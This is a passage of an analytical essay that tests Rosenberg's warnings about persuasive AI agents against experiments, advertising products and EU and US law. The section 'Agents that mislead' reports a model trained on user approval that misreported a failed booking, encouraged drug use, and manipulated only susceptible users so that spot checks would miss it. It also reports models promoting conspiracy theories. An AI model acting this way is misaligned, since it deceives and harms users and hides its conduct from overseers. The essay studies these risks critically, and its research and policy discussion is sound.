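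Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as sponsored that actually were. Participants who noticed no bias score zero. Only about 22% of people noticed any steering by the ordinary persuading chatbot, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured. When the chatbot hid its intent, even fewer people detected the steering, but participants also chose sponsored books about a third less often.

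The label made little difference, even though participants had also received a warning beforehand. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could have been due to chance. Smith and colleagues had much more success with notices during the conversation that named the agent's tactics and incentives. This may be because a "Sponsored" label tells shoppers which product someone paid to promote but doesn't help them judge the chatbot's arguments for it.

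The persuasion does not seem to have harmed participants much. When offered a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, people in the persuasion groups kept the book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in those groups, compared with 1.2 in the search group. However, the sponsored titles were random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, whereas a real sponsor might pay to promote a book because it would not sell on its merits.

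### Voices, faces and emotions

Rosenberg expects a virtual spokesperson with a voice and face to be more persuasive than text. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this with 576 Americans. Some talked about sustainable consumption with a voiced avatar of a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. Others typed to a chatbot or had no conversation. All then chose between more and less sustainable versions of four products at equal prices.

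People who talked with the unnamed woman chose about 0.4 more sustainable products out of four than those who used the text chatbot, which had a similarly neutral persona and the same facts. For the other avatars, the difference was 0.5 to 0.6. The text chatbot did no better than no conversation. These results support Rosenberg, but only on a narrow outcome, since nobody bought anything and the avatars did not increase people's willingness to donate or to share climate information. Voice and face always appeared together, so either could have been responsible. Two months later, among the 287 people who returned, only the whale group still chose more sustainable products than the group with no conversation, and participants could have had another session in between.

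Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, found no such advantage. They had 92 people talk for seven minutes with either a neutral voice agent or a simulated older version of themselves, presented as text, voice or an avatar. All three versions of the older self strengthened people's sense of connection with their future, and their effects did not differ significantly. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured how people related to themselves, which is quite different from whether an AI could persuade them to buy a car.

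One study offers limited evidence on Rosenberg's coffeehouse scenario, in which a couple influences a man by talking to each other. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants rated an AI persuader as more persuasive when they saw it win over a second AI agent than when the second agent resisted. But neither rating differed significantly from the control condition, and the ratings measured how persuasive the agent seemed, not whether anyone changed their mind.

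Rosenberg's most distinctive claim is that agents will read feelings that people do not express in words. Faces are a poor guide to those feelings. *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on how people produce expressions, reports that facial expressions sometimes differ from or contradict what people feel, and that the same stimulus produces different expressions in different people, or in one person at different times. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, criticise researchers for treating expressions as direct readouts of emotion and for relying on posed faces.

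Face-reading software does worse on natural expressions than on posed ones. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* cites an analysis in which more than 75% of spontaneous expressions did not match the standard pattern for their emotion. Software typically classified spontaneous expressions correctly 50% to 70% of the time, and human observers 15% to 65%, so software may match or beat people at this task while still making many mistakes. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, however, describes humans as better at reading subtle and complex expressions, and the software as weak on negative emotions and unsuited to measuring how aroused someone is.

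These findings count against the idea that a machine can read a customer's mind, but facial movements might still provide useful feedback. A salesperson doesn't need to know what a frown means to learn that customers who frown at the price rarely buy. An agent could likewise learn which facial movements precede a purchase without correctly identifying emotions.

It is still unknown whether this would make an agent more persuasive, because no published experiment appears to have compared an agent that reads its listener's emotions from face or voice with an otherwise identical agent that does not. Related work, such as *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), concerns the emotions that agents display rather than detect. Agents that record which tactics worked on a particular user and reuse them also seem to be untested, since the personalization experiments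 supplied facts about people, not a history of what had persuaded them. The other two kinds of adaptation, responding to the user's words and training on many users' reactions, both have at least some experimental evidence.

### Agents that mislead

Training can lead a model to manipulate users even when nobody asks it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. It learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage drug use by users who welcomed encouragement. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and behave properly with nearly everyone else, which would make the problem hard to find in spot checks.

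Further safety training and filters on the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. All the users were simulated, and the descriptions of the susceptible ones hinted that they were gullible or overdependent. The experiment shows that a developer can produce a manipulative agent by accident, but not how often this happens in commercial products or how well such an agent would manipulate real people.

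The evidence on false beliefs comes from experiments with people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard version of GPT-4o promoted the theories about as readily and as effectively. People rated the AI that argued for conspiracies as more informative than the one that argued against them, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

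This bears on epistemic agency more directly than the size of any persuasive effect does. People who can weigh claims should respond differently to true and invented ones, but participants mostly did not. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, listeners' judgments about whether a persuader had lied were almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Participants in the conspiracy study could still revise their beliefs, however. When a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Outside an experiment, a person who has been misled may never receive such a correction.

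Developers can limit the damage. In the last of the four experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies and usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief substantially. In an earlier experiment, instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by roughly two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead.

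The truthful version still raised belief by about 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues suggest it did this by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context, as the well-drilling charity's fundraising agent did. A fact-checker might find no errors in such a conversation.

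## The rules Rosenberg proposes, and what companies and lawmakers have done

Rosenberg's policy proposals are brief, usually a sentence or a paragraph at the end of a paper or column, and he has reworded them over the years. He says he wants narrow restrictions, not aggressive regulation. There are seven main proposals:

- **Feedback loops:** In the 2023 workshop paper, Rosenberg called for a ban on "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes. In the 2026 chapter, he words this as a ban on real-time feedback loops in which agents work to optimize their persuasive impact.
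- **Emotion tracking:** In 2023, he suggested barring platforms from tracking users' emotional reactions in real time through voice, face or other biometrics. In the chapter, Rosenberg asks only for limits, and for a clear notice whenever a device monitors emotions.
- **Disclosure:** In his early 2025 VentureBeat column, he wants agents to state their objective up front, such as selling a car or winning a vote. In the chapter, he adds that virtual spokespeople should look different from human staff and name their sponsor. In his VentureBeat column on wearables, he wants agents to tell users whenever they switch to promoting a third party.
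- **Personal data:** In the 2025 column, he would deny agents any data about a user's background, interests or personality that could help to sway that user.
- **Stored behaviour:** In the chapter, he would let augmented reality platforms monitor where users go and what they do, since the glasses need this to work, but not keep the data.
- **Borrowed features:** He would forbid agents to copy the user's own face, voice, gestures or speech patterns. He cites research in which blending a little of a person's face into a simulated one increased that person's trust.
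- **Product placements:** Virtual objects that a sponsor has paid for would have to glow, shimmer or otherwise stand out from real ones.

Rosenberg words the first proposal differently in different columns, and the wording changes what it would ban. In a column for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, he proposes barring persuasive systems from using people's verbal reactions as well as their emotional ones. Taken literally, that would forbid a sales agent from answering a customer's objection. In the wearables column, he would bar agents from forming control loops around users, which would also rule out an AI tutor. In his May 2024 VentureBeat column, he instead called for a ban, or very strict limits, on interactive conversational advertising. That version covers only conversations that an advertiser pays for, so it would allow the tutor.

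### How much of this now exists

In the same 2024 column, Rosenberg was confident that conversational agents would "impact all our lives within the next two to three years", which meant between May 2026 and May 2027. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 2026, put ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week, about one in seven people alive. He exaggerated in saying "all our lives", but he was roughly right about the speed of adoption.

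Rosenberg was too early about advertising. In the 2025 column, he predicted that by the end of that year agents would become a form of targeted media that could optimize its influence on people. OpenAI did not begin testing ads in ChatGPT until 9 February 2026, and the first ads were labelled boxes below the chatbot's answers. By the end of August, the ad business was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it.

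According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system always considers the current conversation and basic context such as general location when choosing an ad. If users leave personalization on, it can also use their past chats, ChatGPT's memory of them and their responses to earlier ads. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. OpenAI is also introducing a feature that adjusts an ad's wording to the conversation, 최 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*.

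Advertisers can send purchase data back to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The help page describes a system that selects ads partly by their expected outcomes, so it probably learns from users' responses. That would be the kind of feedback loop that search engines and social networks have run for years. It chooses which ad to show and perhaps how to word it, whereas the loop Rosenberg describes chooses the next argument in a conversation.

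OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it states on its help page that ads run on separate systems from the chat model. If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT is not the shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor. The promise matters because the chatbot in the e-book experiment was effective at selling sponsored titles once it was instructed to persuade. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had secretly given its chatbot such an instruction.

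On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a product much closer to the one Rosenberg described. *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI is testing with selected American advertisers. After clicking an ad, a user can start a conversation with an agent that represents the business, explain what matters to them and ask follow-up questions, as Schwartz (2026) describes in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*. The agent is a virtual spokesperson without a face, and it strongly resembles the one in Rosenberg's patent application on conversational advertising. But the conversation is labelled and kept separate from the user's original chat, so the user has reason to expect a one-sided case. OpenAI has not described any system that reads users' emotions or learns which arguments work on them.

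ChatGPT also carries no political advertising, and OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about politics and health. The largest official market for influence through conversation therefore excludes propaganda, which Rosenberg fears more than upselling. A government or party could still build its own agent to spread propaganda.

Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to target ads since 16 December 2025, according to *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025), an article by Proton, which sells privacy products. Such targeting lets a company use what people confide to an assistant, even if the chatbot itself promotes nothing. What people confide may be more revealing than what they click on.

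Meta's personal agent, Muse, comes closer to the assistant in Rosenberg's columns. Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (2026) reports that it is free and helps people make purchases. Muse had 4 million users in early October, and TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes its internal instructions. Every hour, Muse updates its files on the user and the people in the user's messages. It infers goals that the user has never stated and records which prompts work best. The instructions give the example of a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. Muse agents also pass on lessons, with names removed, that Meta uses to improve the product. These can include when nudges are most persuasive.

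Muse therefore keeps a record of what influences each user and helps Meta learn from many users at once, both of which Rosenberg predicted. Users may want a nudge to go to bed, and Meta says that Muse's data does not reach its advertising system. Users can also inspect the files, which is more openness than Rosenberg expected. But Meta could use the same records on behalf of a sponsor just by changing its policy, without any new technology.

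OpenAI sells a competing personal agent called Dots. AI glasses have also become a mass product. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025. No company appears to sell advertisers simulated people or objects that show up in the wearer's view, so the coffeehouse couple remains hypothetical.

### European law

In the CEPA column, written in 2023 while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, Rosenberg complained that the bill dealt with these risks only peripherally and never mentioned conversational AI. The final Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't use the term either. But the 2021 draft already covered systems that interact with people and required companies to tell users they were dealing with a machine, which weakens his complaint. Lawmakers later widened the draft's ban on subliminal techniques to include "purposefully manipulative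 or deceptive techniques". One of the final Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, mentions virtual reality as a technology that could make manipulation easier.

That ban, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems whose techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This distortion of people's decisions can be the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator does not always have to prove that a company intended it.

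The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what worries Rosenberg. The woman who buys good running shoes from an assistant with a hidden sponsor has not been significantly harmed, though a man whom an agent talks into a ruinous car loan might have been. Someone whom an agent persuades to believe a conspiracy theory has lost some of the control over their own beliefs that Rosenberg wants to protect, but may not have made any decision that the Act covers. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission also distinguished manipulation from lawful persuasion and did not treat personalized advertising as manipulative in itself.

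The Act's limits on emotion recognition are narrower than those Rosenberg proposes. It bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere such systems are legal but count as high-risk, and whoever uses one must inform the people exposed to it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027. Inferring someone's mood from typed words does not count as emotion recognition under the Act, because text is not biometric data. A text agent can look for signs of hesitation without falling under these rules.

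Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to design conversational systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. TIME found that Muse is instructed never to refer to itself as "AI" in voice mode. A company might defend such an instruction by arguing that anyone who has installed an AI agent already knows what it is. The duty does not require companies to disclose a sponsor or an influence objective. Older EU consumer law partly fills this gap by prohibiting traders from hiding the commercial purpose of what they show consumers. That law should already cover the coffeehouse couple, although it does not require a visual marker such as a glow.

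EU rules that took full effect in October 2025 require paid political ads to name their sponsor and restrict the use of personal data to target them. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. This is weaker than the ban Rosenberg proposes on storing behavioural data, because a company can make long-term personalization the purpose. Neither these rules nor the AI Act specifically bans agents that copy the user's own features.

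The Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and member states have yet to take positions on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban all traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements. As the blog summarises it, Article 10 would apply even without significant harm, so it could cover the running-shoe assistant if courts treat a conversation as part of an interface.

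The proposal is weaker on personal data. It would ban ads based on profiling when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the trader uses sensitive data such as health or political opinions. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the article on advertising doesn't include that ban. An agent could still use the knowledge that an adult customer is lonely, or buys more when tired, unless that counted as manipulation under the general rule.

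Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal also recognizes that some AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. She is an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, and worries that companies will use the switch as a defence when accused of manipulation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well from AI agents. The proposal would do little about propaganda, because it covers dealings between businesses and consumers.

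### American law

The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include presenting a chatbot as neutral while taking money from a seller. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The agency was seeking information and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

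State laws mostly address bots that pose as human and the safety of vulnerable users. Since 2019, California has banned people from hiding that a bot is artificial in order to deceive someone into a purchase or influence a vote. The bot's operator can comply by disclosing that it is a bot. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and adds protections for minors. It exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it probably would not cover a typical sales agent.

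Utah's law comes closest to Rosenberg's proposals, though it covers only mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, companies offering these chatbots have had to identify any advertisement in the conversation and disclose its sponsor. They also may not use what a user tells the chatbot to choose or tailor an ad. The law combines Rosenberg's disclosure rule with a workable version of his personal data rule, because the chatbot can still use what users tell it to help them.

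A broader version of either rule would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using doctors' prescription records without their consent to tailor sales pitches to them. The law gave doctors roughly the protection Rosenberg wants for everyone. A state may ban misleading advertising and can often require sellers to disclose plain facts, so a rule against hidden sponsors has a good chance of surviving. A ban on truthful sales conversations that adapt to the customer would be much harder to defend.

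Political and charitable speech has stronger protection. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court rejected a requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. It did not rule out requiring fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals. Rosenberg's proposed rules would therefore be hardest to apply to the influence he considers most dangerous. It is unclear whether this protection covers software's words at all. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

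Restricting emotion tracking may be easier, because measuring a customer's pupils with a camera is data collection rather than speech. Illinois already requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of face geometry or voiceprints, though software that detects a smile without recording the geometry of the face may fall outside that law. But under *Sorrell*, a rule about data still raises a free-speech problem if its aim is to weaken a sales pitch. A rule that protected people's bodies from monitoring for any commercial purpose would be easier to defend.

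### Enforcing a ban on persuasive loops

Every useful conversation, including a good tutor's, adapts to the other person, so a ban has to depend on the purpose of the adaptation or on who is paying for it. Rosenberg's 2023 wording covers only loops with "persuasive purposes", but a company could try to avoid the rule by calling its sales agent a shopping helper. An agent trained to increase sales may also learn to manipulate customers even if nobody at the company wants it to.

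One response is to drop intent from the test. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposes a definition of manipulation that does not require intent, but concedes that the definition may be too broad. The AI Act takes the same approach by referring to objective or effect. But a test based on effects is hard to apply, because a regulator has to estimate what the customer would have done if the agent had behaved differently.

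A better reply is that regulators could judge an agent's purpose from records, including the sponsor's contract and invoice, the agent's written instructions, and the developer's decisions about which results to reward in training. They could, for example, forbid companies to select or reward an agent's replies according to how far those replies change a user's beliefs or increase purchases. This rule would cover the reply-selecting agents in the *Levers* project, but not a tutor whose developer rewarded pupils' results on later tests.

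Such a rule would not address the whole problem. Williams and colleagues produced a manipulative model by rewarding it for users' approval, which is also how a developer might try to make an honest assistant more helpful. The rule would also leave much of an agent's persuasive power intact, because an agent that never adapted could still overwhelm people with facts. Banning the use of personal data might also achieve less than Rosenberg expects, since personalization added little in most of the political experiments.

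Rosenberg's 2024 proposal to ban or strictly limit conversational advertising avoids most of the difficulty of establishing purpose, because payments are easier to find than motives. It would also ban or severely restrict Sponsored Agents, including one that truthfully answers a customer's questions about a tent. A compromise would allow labelled sales agents but forbid anyone to pay for influence over an assistant that presents itself as the user's own. This compromise should not rely on a small "Sponsored" label, which barely reduced persuasion in the e-book experiment.

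### Loyalty and training data

The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that people trust with their data. It would forbid using the data or designing products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. For a personal agent, this duty fits Rosenberg's concern better than a ban on feedback loops does. Muse could remember that someone responds to nudges at 10 p.m. and use this to help them finish a tax return, but not to sell them a sofa for a sponsor. The duty would depend on the relationship, so it would not apply to a car dealer's openly labelled agent.

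It is hard to decide what counts as a person's best interests. If a user wants to save money but also loves new shoes, an agent could plausibly claim to be loyal whether it recommended another pair or advised against it. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection to a related proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. They argued that a company that relies on targeted advertising also has duties to its shareholders, which conflict with its duties to users. This objection is strongest for agents that advertising companies offer for free. Charging for a subscription reduces the conflict, but the company can still take money from sponsors.

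Another approach is to make agents less able to manipulate people by keeping material about human weaknesses out of their training. A rule could stop developers from deliberately adding material on sales tactics or cognitive biases. Removing all such material would be much harder, because novels, court records and ordinary arguments are full of people exploiting one another's weaknesses. It could also make an agent worse at warning an elderly user that a caller's urgent story is a scam.

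Records of what worked on actual customers are a better target for regulation than general knowledge of psychology. A model can learn from a textbook that people fear missing out, but it needs data from real conversations to learn which sentence makes a hesitant customer pay. A rule could let a company keep such records to investigate complaints but bar it from training its sales agents on them. Unlike a ban on real-time loops, this rule would cover agents that learned before they went on sale.
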